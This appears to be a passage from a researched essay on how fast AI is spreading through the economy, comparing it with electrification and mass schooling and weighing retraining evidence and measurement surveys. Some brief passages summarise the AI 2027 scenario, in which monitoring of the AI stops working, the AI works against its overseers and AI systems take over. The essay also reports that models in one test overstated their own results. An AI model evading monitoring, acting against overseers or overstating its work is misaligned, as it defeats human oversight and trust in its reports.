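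Whether the argument holds for AI depends on what engineers are still needed for, since AI systems now write much of the software that connects them to a firm's records. If AI comes to write most of that software, a hospital may find an engineer more easily than a nurse who understands both the ward and the software well enough to say what should change. A study could compare hospitals with the same AI system to see whether the number of engineers or the number of such nurses better predicts how much each hospital uses it.

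### Retraining adults

Retraining is the most popular proposal for helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarises a 2026 review by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's economist Maxim Massenkoff, which combined 56 randomised American studies and added experiments from Europe. For every hundred people offered a place, two or three more had a job than would have otherwise. Earnings rose by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person, so the extra pay would take about thirteen years to match the cost. Governments recovered more than half their spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and overall the programmes roughly broke even.

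A few programmes did several times better. They worked with employers in an industry short of staff and placed people directly into jobs there. But attempts to repeat them elsewhere often failed, and Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic sells AI, though it gains little by reporting that the favourite remedy is weak. Work Shift notes that the review left out apprenticeships and vocational courses in high schools.

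American records raise a further doubt about retraining. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examined more than 23 million records from the main federal job-training law. The programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Where pay rose, it may only have been returning to normal after a temporary drop. However, very few participants received formal retraining, so the study is better evidence about an underfunded service than about what a good course can do.

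Other results are more encouraging. Karen Ni and colleagues found that displaced workers benefited from training even in occupations at risk of automation, according to Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025). In Denmark, Chicago Booth Review's *How Should We Help Workers Exposed to Offshoring?* reports, classroom training helped jobless people from occupations at high risk of moving abroad. Those from safer occupations, such as nurses and firefighters, gained almost no extra hours of work after two years. A programme limited to the people most at risk might therefore do better than the averages suggest. Freund, Novella and Rosas found in *Bridging Skills and Employment* that rigorous studies of advanced digital training, the kind most relevant to AI, remain scarce.

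### Children are not displaced workers

Prussia's schools are a poor guide to retraining laid-off adults. They taught children general skills long before anyone knew which industries would come, and the children had no wages to lose. A laid-off bookkeeper of fifty has rent to pay, has fewer working years to recover the cost of a course, and needs skills that employers will pay for soon. Leung and Pei (2023), in *Further Education During Unemployment*, found that unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled at colleges and similar institutions earned about 6% more than comparable people who had not enrolled, but only after three to four years. They earned less in the meantime.

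Schooling the young changes a workforce slowly. If careers last about 45 years and workers are spread evenly across ages, even a perfect new course for every school leaver would reach only 22% of workers after ten years. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of education than those born 75 years earlier, in 1876.

The two also place different demands on teachers and classrooms. A school system can plan for roughly the same number of six-year-olds each September, but layoffs can come all at once. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this with a retraining system that can complete only so many people a year:

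completions = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, U is the number of people retraining or waiting, and ρ is the rate at which they would finish if there were no queue. Suppose Z is 100,000 and retraining takes a year without a queue. If 20,000 people are retraining or waiting, about 18,000 finish annually, or nine in ten. If there are 300,000, about 95,000 finish, fewer than one in three. Some of the rest give up and leave the labour force.

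Levy Yeyati then compares two futures in which AI eventually displaces the same number of workers. If adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% if it takes 4.4 years. The 8% comes from data on past displaced workers, but the 26% comes from the model and depends on assumptions about how fast courses can expand and how people respond to a queue. AI tutors might raise capacity considerably, if employers trusted the qualifications. Faster adoption is still likely to push more workers out permanently, because programmes that work for a few hundred people in a trial would also have to find instructors and employers for hundreds of thousands.

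Retraining is also only one option. Equitable Growth (2026) describes a paper on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. The paper's first priority is limiting harm to workers, for example by favouring AI that assists them over AI that replaces them, and by strengthening the safety net.

One reason mass schooling is still relevant to adults is that most workers in rich countries have already been through it. If Becker and colleagues are right that basic education helps people adapt to unfamiliar methods, AI is reaching a far better prepared population than the power loom did. That would help explain why many people have learned to use chatbots without taking a course, but that schooling offers little help to someone who has lost their job.

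Roodman and Massenkoff mainly recommend investing now in testing and scaling the most promising programmes, including by rapidly expanding a leading one for a specific group of workers and measuring the results. If the gains took as long to appear as they did in Ohio, a programme that enrolled people in early 2027 would not show its full results until 2030 or 2031.

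## The view that AI will change too fast for these precedents to guide

Some researchers expect AI to have remade the world before a retraining trial begun in 2027 could report its results. They think the dynamo, the power loom and the village school are poor guides because people will not have the decades to adjust to AI that they had with each of those.

The best-known statement of this view is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues about an invented American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to do its AI research. With AI's help, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (better methods, as distinct from more chips) reaches 1.5 times its old pace in early 2026, three times in January 2027 and about fifty times in September 2027. By October 2027 AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, although unemployment has risen by only one percentage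 point. In one of the story's two endings, AI systems take over the economy and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems whose reasoning its staff can follow.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that much of this is guesswork. One of them, Eli Lifland, explains in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted to offer specific hypotheses even where a particular one was unlikely. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing.

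MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do researchers' work would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening in the decade after 1925. On that timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

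### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the argument from speed runs roughly like this:

1. AI comes to do most of the work of improving AI, so it improves faster.
2. This continues until AI can do nearly all the intellectual work of research.
3. Research then speeds up so much that a century of technology arrives in a decade.
4. Firms, governments and households take up the new technology about as fast as it arrives.
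5. In the past, people adapted by trying things and correcting mistakes over many years, which they will no longer have.

If all five premises hold, studies of past adaptation are of little use, but none of the premises is certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves give only about even odds that AI research done by AI would keep accelerating without ever more chips, though they think the third premise could hold even if it didn't.

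Their case for the third premise is mostly arithmetic. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of AI "researchers" could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, if AI now contributes 1% as much research as people do, it would contribute about a quarter as much in a year and about six times as much in two years.

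Adding researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally, because the easier discoveries come first and people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century's progress in ten years would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that period, nearly doubling each year. In their conservative case, once AI's research effort matches that of humans, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

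That leaves a large margin for error, but experiments reduce it. Having more minds work on a drug does not shorten a two-year trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for such delays. They add that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply the century's progress even if medicine made none. This may be true of technology on average, but it is a weak reply for anyone studying society, because a century of progress in mathematics could leave a care home or a primary school largely unchanged.

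The two works disagree about the fourth premise. *AI 2027* depends on it holding at least for governments, armies and new factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse largely reject it. They expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people still think, talk and learn at the usual rate and parliaments keep to their usual schedules. They compare this to living through all of the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

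"AI is too fast" can mean three things. AI may improve faster than earlier technologies did. It may help with its own deployment, which would make it spread faster. Or it may replace the human judgement that past adaptation relied on. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the other two.

### Faster improvement

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21%. If immature technology delayed steam, as Crafts thought, that source of delay is disappearing quickly for AI.

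AI also seems to be speeding up AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen staff and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a composite of benchmarks had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

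The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

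Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI.) The comparison is about right if one takes METR's central figure, because the overall pace of progress in *AI 2027* doubles in March 2027, five months after METR's assessment. If the figure is 1.3 instead, Anthropic would be no further along than the scenario's fictional company.

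Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is evidence against such rapid change. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

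The two results are compatible, because AI can speed up research without supplying the ideas. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project deciding what to try and the other half writing code and running tests. If AI cut the second half to nothing, projects would go twice as fast, but further improvement in AI's coding would not speed them up any more. Epoch's test is a reason to expect a ceiling of this kind until AI gets better at deciding what to try. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Repeating Epoch's test with each new model, using methods too recent to be in its training data, would help settle whether there is such a ceiling.

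### AI that helps to install itself

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters set the pace of diffusion. A hospital that bought an older tool for predicting sepsis had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot can just type in the case. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

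Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures mislead, because "deployment is not diffusion". In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are too old to show what doctors do now, and the two surveys measured different things. Still, AI may well spread much faster as an adviser than as something with authority to act, since a doctor needs nobody's permission to consult a chatbot, whereas Nolla Health needed Utah's permission before its system could prescribe an acne cream.

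Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples supports both sides. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. That is good evidence that access does not ensure use. Use then rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically selects when to think and so removed a choice that most users had not learned to make. A maker of electric motors could not have sped up adoption in this way, because it could not rearrange its customers' factories overnight.

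AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. The companies are skilled and lightly regulated, and METR's findings suggest that they use their own models heavily. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year before it hires OpenBrain in the project's scenario. Signing a contract only begins the process of adoption, though, and in the scenario the department's procurement rules then slow the work.

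Other institutions in *AI 2027* are slow too. In 2028, with AI far beyond any human expert, new medicines still move through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" pace. Factories go up quickly in special economic zones, where AI directs the builders and governments have waived the rules because they fear a rival power. So even in the story, AI's ability to organise construction speeds up diffusion only after governments have decided to allow it.

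A researcher could test this directly by following firms that are installing the same system, some using AI agents for the set-up and others using the usual consultants, and timing each stage separately. If the agents cut the technical work from six months to two weeks but legal approval still took a year, the second claim would be true of the software but would make little practical difference to the firm.

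### Handing over judgement

When factories changed over to electricity, architects and managers worked out what to do, and when mill towns became unhealthy, doctors and members of Parliament argued about the remedy. The machines had no part in these decisions, whereas in the scenario *AI 2027* the AI helps decide what to do. When OpenBrain's researchers propose ideas, the AI replies that it tested them three weeks ago. By 2028 officials nearly always accept its recommendations, and the systems meant to monitor it no longer work.

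Narayanan and Kapoor expect nearly the opposite. They think more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, observes that this outcome is partly a choice. Businesses will always be tempted to let AI finish larger jobs alone, and whether they keep people in charge depends on law, liability and how often the AI makes mistakes.

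For now, AI makes mistakes often enough that people are still needed. On projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 would produce work worse than a professional's nearly six times in ten, and a person would have to catch it. The models in Epoch's test also overstated their results when they wrote them up, which suggests they are poor judges of their own work.

People are nevertheless handing over some decisions. In Utah's acne pilot, the state specified in advance each step in loosening physicians' review, and it can reverse those steps. A handover would be much harder to detect in an office where staff gradually stop reading what they sign, because the record would show an official's signature either way. Researchers could check for this by counting how often officials alter an AI's recommendations and by inserting a few obviously faulty ones.

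This third claim, if true, would do the most to make the precedents less useful as guides. David, Thompson and Paglayan all explain change by what owners, workers and rulers wanted and could get. If AI came to make most decisions in their place, these explanations would be about the wrong actors, even if the change took fifty years.

### When only the technology is fast

Many AI researchers separate what AI can do from what society will do with it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of these researchers. The researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates deserve little trust because they shift by ten to fifteen years with the wording of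 the question, the second was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2023. But the 69-year gap shows that people who expect very capable machines need not expect society to change as quickly.

If it does not, the result could be worse than either a slow change or a uniformly fast one. In Levy Yeyati's model, faster adoption pushes more displaced workers out of the labour force permanently, mainly because training courses cannot expand in time. Rules would also lag further behind the AI they govern. For example, Utah's acne pilot runs for a year. If AI keeps improving at the rate of METR's central estimate, the models on sale when the pilot ends will be ahead of those on sale when it began by as much as models used to advance in two years.

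AI companies have trouble keeping up as well. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of the models it had in mid-July. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came nearly four months after mid-July, even though the reviewers had unusually good access.

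Haste also makes decisions worse. Robert Kennedy wrote after the Cuban missile crisis that if he and President Kennedy's other advisers had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a much riskier course. They had time to compare an air strike with Pearl Harbor and decide against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some institutions have to change beforehand, for instance by removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using advanced AI and by agreeing on how to share power.

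This version of the fast view makes some of the history more useful. A researcher who accepts it has good reason to study why England took nearly half a century after its first school grant to make attendance compulsory, and which steps could have come sooner.

### The slow-diffusion reply

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important limits lie outside the AI, so they do not regard self-improving AI as the main point of disagreement. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not holding it up. In law, competition can cancel out the gain, because a case may end no sooner if both sides can write twice as many motions.

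These are good examples, and they count against the second claim more than the first. The two sides talk past each other about learning to drive, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the two decades that self-driving cars have taken. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn in a few months, so a better AI could too. It probably could, but better AI shortens the time it takes to learn much more than the time it takes to prove something safe. Fatal crashes are rare, so even an AI that had learned in an afternoon would have to drive a very long way before anyone could show that it had fewer of them than people do.

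The reply is weaker for work that needs no such proof, including much of AI research. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. A year later METR judged that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace. AI was still not improving itself without people, but it was closer to doing so than "nowhere close" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. They also think the two views are so different that a mixture risks being inconsistent, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's position, which combines very fast technology with slow institutions, looks coherent.

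### Mechanisms that would survive

How much of the history would still apply depends on which of the three claims is true. The table shows how the main mechanisms from the earlier precedents would be affected if each claim were true. The entries are inferences that neither camp has proposed.

| Mechanism | If AI only improves faster | If it also speeds its own deployment | If it also replaces human judgement |
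|---|---|---|---|
| Firms gain only after they reorganise (electrification) | Survives | Survives with a shorter wait, except for buildings and legal approval | Mostly fails, since AI would do the reorganising |
| Wages catch up once investment does (Engels' pause) | Survives while machines need workers | Survives on the same condition | Fails, because more investment would replace more workers |
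| Workers need bargaining power to share the gains | Survives | Survives, with less time to organise | Survives, but workers have little left to withhold |
| People gain the skills they practise (the Vai) | Survives | Survives | Survives, and suggests that people would get worse at judging |
| Governments act from fear and rivalry (mass schooling) | Survives | Survives | Survives while people still govern |

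The mechanisms involving power and skill hold up better than those involving timing. An estimate that AI will need forty years because electricity did would be worthless if even the second claim were true. The weavers' experience would remain relevant under all three claims, since it shows what can happen to people whose work loses its value before they have a vote or a union.

The precedent of rivalry between states remains particularly relevant even if AI changes quickly, and the plot of *AI 2027* depends on such rivalry. A committee of company leaders and officials has evidence that the AI is working against them, and can stop using it. In the darker ending, they vote six to four to keep using it, largely because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. French politicians, who spent money on schools after the defeat of 1870, would have recognised this concern about a rival.

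## How fast AI is spreading, measured against earlier technologies

Whether AI is spreading faster than electricity or the personal computer did is disputed, and the answer depends on which measure of AI use a researcher compares with which historical series. Both sides can cite the August 2026 wave of a survey published on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. It found that about 61% of working-age Americans use generative AI, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, but that workers use it in only about one working hour in twenty.

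### The S-shaped curve

Economists usually describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here s is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year t, t0 is the year when half of them have adopted it, and r sets the speed of adoption. The share grows at a rate of r × s × (1 − s) a year, which is highest when s is one half.

The formula gives the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Over that period the ratio of users to non-users grows 81-fold, from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1. Because the ratio grows exponentially at the rate r, this takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.39/r. If r is 0.1, the rise takes 44 years, roughly a working life. If r is 0.5, it takes about 9 years. In Levy Yeyati's model of retraining, the rise takes 14.6 years in the slow scenario and 4.4 years in the fast one, so r is about 0.3 and 1 respectively.

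In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves like this to the share of corn land that American farmers planted with hybrid seed (recounted in Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, 2026). Economists have since offered two main kinds of explanation for the shape. People may learn about a technology from those who already have it, so it spreads fastest when there are many users to learn from and many people still to persuade. Or potential users may differ in how much they would gain, so a large hospital buys early and a village surgery waits until the product is cheaper or better.

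Rapid improvement in AI models will speed up adoption if people are waiting for a good enough product, but not by much if they are mostly waiting to learn from colleagues. Both explanations produce an S-shaped curve, so finding that such a curve fits the adoption data well cannot show which is right. A jump in adoption straight after the release of a much better or cheaper model would suggest that people had been waiting for the product.

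### When technologies reached each country

The best-known evidence across countries comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 166 countries over two centuries and 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, cellphones and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred when a country adopted a technology from how its use grew afterwards. Use rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and then more gradually. If Argentina's powered merchant fleet was growing faster than America's in the same year, after allowing for income, Argentina had probably started later. In the 2008 version of their paper, they estimate that steam and motor ships reached the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The method often fails. Nearly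 a third of the estimates dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those.

Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies arrive sooner. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers did not start it. They point out that the trend cannot continue forever, since the lag would eventually fall below zero.

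The 45-year average measures the lag between a technology's invention and its first adoption in a country, not how long it then takes to spread through society. Chatbots had almost no such lag in most of the world, so the average is little help in predicting what happens next.

### How much countries use what they have

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated the adoption lag for each of 25 technologies in up to 139 countries. They also estimated how intensively each country used the technology once it arrived, adjusting for the size of its economy and comparing it with the Western average.

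| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity in a typical country (Western average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in how long they took to adopt new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. The internet reached a typical country within a few years, but people there then used it about half as much as people in Western countries did. According to Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in adoption lags and intensity of use together account for about three-quarters of the growth since 1820 in the income gap between Western countries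 and the rest. Lags mattered more in the nineteenth century and intensity in the twentieth.

Fink and his co-authors updated this work to cover 31 technologies. They found an average lag of 41 years, but only 2 years for 4G mobile networks. They also report that the old pattern has reversed for mobile technology, with developing countries using 4G at 135% of the intensity of advanced ones. The reversal is less encouraging than it looks because their 4G data count everyone who lives within range of a network, so someone who cannot afford a phone counts the same as someone who is online all day.

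AI may be following the older pattern. *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), divides each country's share of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by its share of the world's working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6 and Nigeria 0.2, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore. A gap that large is hard to explain by brand preference alone, though the index covers only one company's product and Nigerians may prefer another chatbot.

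The logistic curve is also less useful for describing how much people use a technology than for describing how many people use it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not spread logistically when measured by intensity of use. That makes sense because the share of homes with electricity stops at 100%, but a home with electric light can use more electricity by adding a refrigerator and then an electric car.

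### Four things to count

A survey can measure how many people or organisations have access to AI, how many use it, how heavily they use it, or how many have reorganised their work around it. A dental practice that uses AI to transcribe appointments has reorganised only once it changes how it works, for example by booking more patients because the dentists no longer stay late to type.

Surveys of AI seem to contradict each other largely because they count different things on this list, and for different units, such as employers or workers. In a hypothetical town, there are ten employers: nine cafés with ten staff each and a hospital with 910. Only the hospital has AI, and 300 of its staff use it for a tenth of their hours.

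- 10% of employers use AI.
- 91% of workers have an employer that uses it.
- 30% of workers use it themselves.
- AI assists 3% of working hours.

All four statements are true, and a newspaper could base a headline on any of them. The last figure is the share of workers who use AI multiplied by the share of their hours in which they use it. If half of all workers used AI for 5% of their hours, the figure would be 2.5% of all work hours.

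### The American figures

The United States has the most detailed surveys, though their results differ. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% had in the latest results, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

Most American firms are small, and small firms use AI less, so adoption looks lower when measured by share of firms than by share of workers. Jeffrey Allen's Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ only 27% of workers. At the end of 2025, the Census survey put adoption at about 18% of firms. A survey of executives, which gave large employers more weight, found that 78% of workers had an employer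 that used AI. Weighting explains only part of this gap, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, weighted the bureau's own data by employment and got only 32%. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may feel some pressure to say that they use AI.

Survey wording also affects measured adoption. The Census Bureau asked businesses only about AI used "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it broadened the question. The share reporting AI use rose from 10% in October 2025 to about 18% by the end of the year, probably mostly because of the new wording. Among manufacturers, the new wording raised the figure by 159%, perhaps because companies that used AI only for other tasks, such as writing advertisements, had been answering no.

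Surveys of workers give higher figures than the Census survey of firms. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026 found that half used AI at work at some point in the year and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). In August 2026, 40.5% of workers in the survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, cited at the start of this section, said they used generative AI for their job. They used it for 5.3% of all working hours and said it had saved them time equal to 2.1% of all hours.

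People who use AI at work use it for about 13% of their hours (5.3 divided by 40.5), or about five hours in a 40-hour week. If everyone else used it to the same extent, AI would still assist only about 13% of all work hours. From here, growth in hours of use per person matters at least as much as growth in the number of users.

Narayanan's arithmetic implied that AI raises output in an assisted hour by 25%. Workers' own estimates would imply a gain of about 40%, since they say that AI saves them about 0.4 hours for every hour they spend with it (2.1 divided by 5.3). But people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken, and an employee who finishes early may not do more work.

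There is much less evidence of reorganisation. The Census Bureau's supplementary questions about AI covered 15 business functions, such as marketing and human resources, and 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score large companies' annual reports, in which false statements are illegal. In 2025, 11% of the companies had integrated AI deeply into their business processes, and another 10% used it in producing goods or delivering services. Two-thirds of the deep adopters were technology firms. Some of those sell AI, so their reports would discuss it at length regardless of how much they used it internally.

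Yu and his co-authors also found a J-curve in profits, which were lower among firms partway to deep adoption and higher among those that had reached it. This fits the idea that reorganising is costly at first, although profitable firms may have had more money to spend on AI. Revenue per employee was no higher at deep adopters.

### Fitting the curve to AI

Putting these figures into the logistic formula gives only a rough projection. For businesses, the rise from about 18% at the end of 2025 to 25% in late 2026 gives an r of roughly 0.46. If every business eventually adopts AI, the rise from 10% to 90% would take just under ten years.

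The workers' figures show how much such a result can depend on one wave of a survey. In November 2024, 31% of workers used generative AI for their job. By May 2026, 45.2% did (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). These two figures imply that use takes about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of workers. Replacing the May figure with August's 40.5% raises the estimate to more than 18 years.

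One wave is not enough evidence to conclude that Americans are giving up on AI. The share of working hours also fell, from 6.3% to 5.3%, but August holidays or chance variation in the sample could explain this. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the time saved also dipped in the third quarter of 2025, from 1.81% of hours to 1.75%, then rose to 2.00% in the fourth. If the November and February waves are also low, a real slowdown will be the more likely explanation.

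A harder problem is that the calculation assumes everyone will eventually adopt AI. If only 60% of workers ever find generative AI useful for their jobs, the figures up to May imply that the rise takes about six years and was already three-quarters complete. A fast start can therefore mean either that AI will soon be everywhere or that it will soon stop spreading. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher report that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so people doing very similar work differ in whether they use it. Some non-users will adopt it later, but others have probably tried it and gone back to their old methods. A survey asking non-users whether they had tried it could help to estimate how many workers will eventually use it.

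### Which comparisons are like with like

The table sorts the main historical series by what they counted and puts the closest American figure for AI beside them.

| What it counts | Historical series | AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Cities with a printing press; people within range of a 4G network | 78% of workers have an employer that uses AI (November 2025) |
| Use | Homes with electric light; people who use a computer at work | 40.5% of workers use generative AI for their job (August 2026); 25% of businesses use AI (late 2026) |
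| Intensity | Electric motors' share of factory power; steam horsepower per worker; telephone lines relative to national income | 5.3% of working hours (August 2026) |
| Reorganisation | No regular series | 11% of S&P 500 companies have AI deep in their business processes (2025) |

Signatures and school registers do not fit neatly into any row, because a signature is evidence of a skill and enrolment shows only that a child had access to teaching.

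The comparison with personal computers at work is fair because it measures use of both technologies, counting from each one's first mass-market product. In late 2024 Bick and colleagues found that generative AI was spreading through workplaces about as fast as the computer had. It has since moved ahead, reaching about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took, according to the Harvard tracker. This is partly because offices already had the computers that AI runs on.

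Other popular comparisons are weaker. Appel and colleagues, for example, note that electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, and that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most American homes. Farms had to wait for power lines and families had to buy an expensive machine, so comparing those delays with the spread of a free website mainly shows that websites are easier to distribute.

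The closest comparison for intensity of use is between AI's share of working hours and electric motors' share of factory power. AI has started much faster on this measure. It passed 5% of working hours in under four years, while motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power more than fifteen years after the first central stations opened. The comparison is rough, because a motor supplied all the power for its machine, while the worker may still do most of the work in an hour counted as AI-assisted.

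People who expect rapid change are right about access and use, at least in the United States. The slow-diffusion view was always mainly about reorganisation. The evidence on how AI affects reorganisation covers only a few years, and there is no regular historical series to compare it with.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

AI's share of working hours could distinguish the two views fairly soon. Electric motors went from about 5% of factory power to half in roughly 21 years, a logistic growth rate (r) of 0.14 a year. If AI's share of hours grew at that rate from August 2026, it would reach about 7% in August 2028, compared with about 13% if r were 0.5. The survey estimate moved by a full percentage point between May and August, so one more year of data might not distinguish the two paths, but two years should. Intensity does not follow a logistic curve for long, so these rates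 are useful for comparing the next few years but not for forecasting 2050.

Measuring the share of working hours in which people use AI leaves out the work that AI agents do unattended. If an agent processes invoices overnight, that share may fall as AI does more. Researchers could ask firms what proportion of invoices, claims or support requests they complete without a person. Jeffrey Allen also calls for research on how many tokens customers buy, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Token purchases would be the nearest equivalent to horsepower, although an inefficient system also uses a lot of tokens.

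The Census Bureau has begun to measure reorganisation with a supplement that asked businesses about training, changes to workflow and new investment in technology (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Only about 10% of businesses responded, so the bureau would need to check whether the others differ. Asking the same firms the same questions every year would show how long each one took to change its workflow after it first used AI. That interval corresponds to the time between a factory installing its first electric motor and changing its layout. The comparison with electricity would be a poor guide to timing if most firms that began using AI in 2023 had changed their workflow within three years, but it would look much stronger if hardly any had, however many people were using chatbots.

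## How research informed the response to factories and schools

Better measurements of AI's spread will help governments and employers only if the results arrive in time to inform their decisions. Researchers faced the same problem when factories and state schools were new. In Britain, which industrialised first, one inquiry led to a law within months, while others took decades to have any effect.

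### The late arrival of social science

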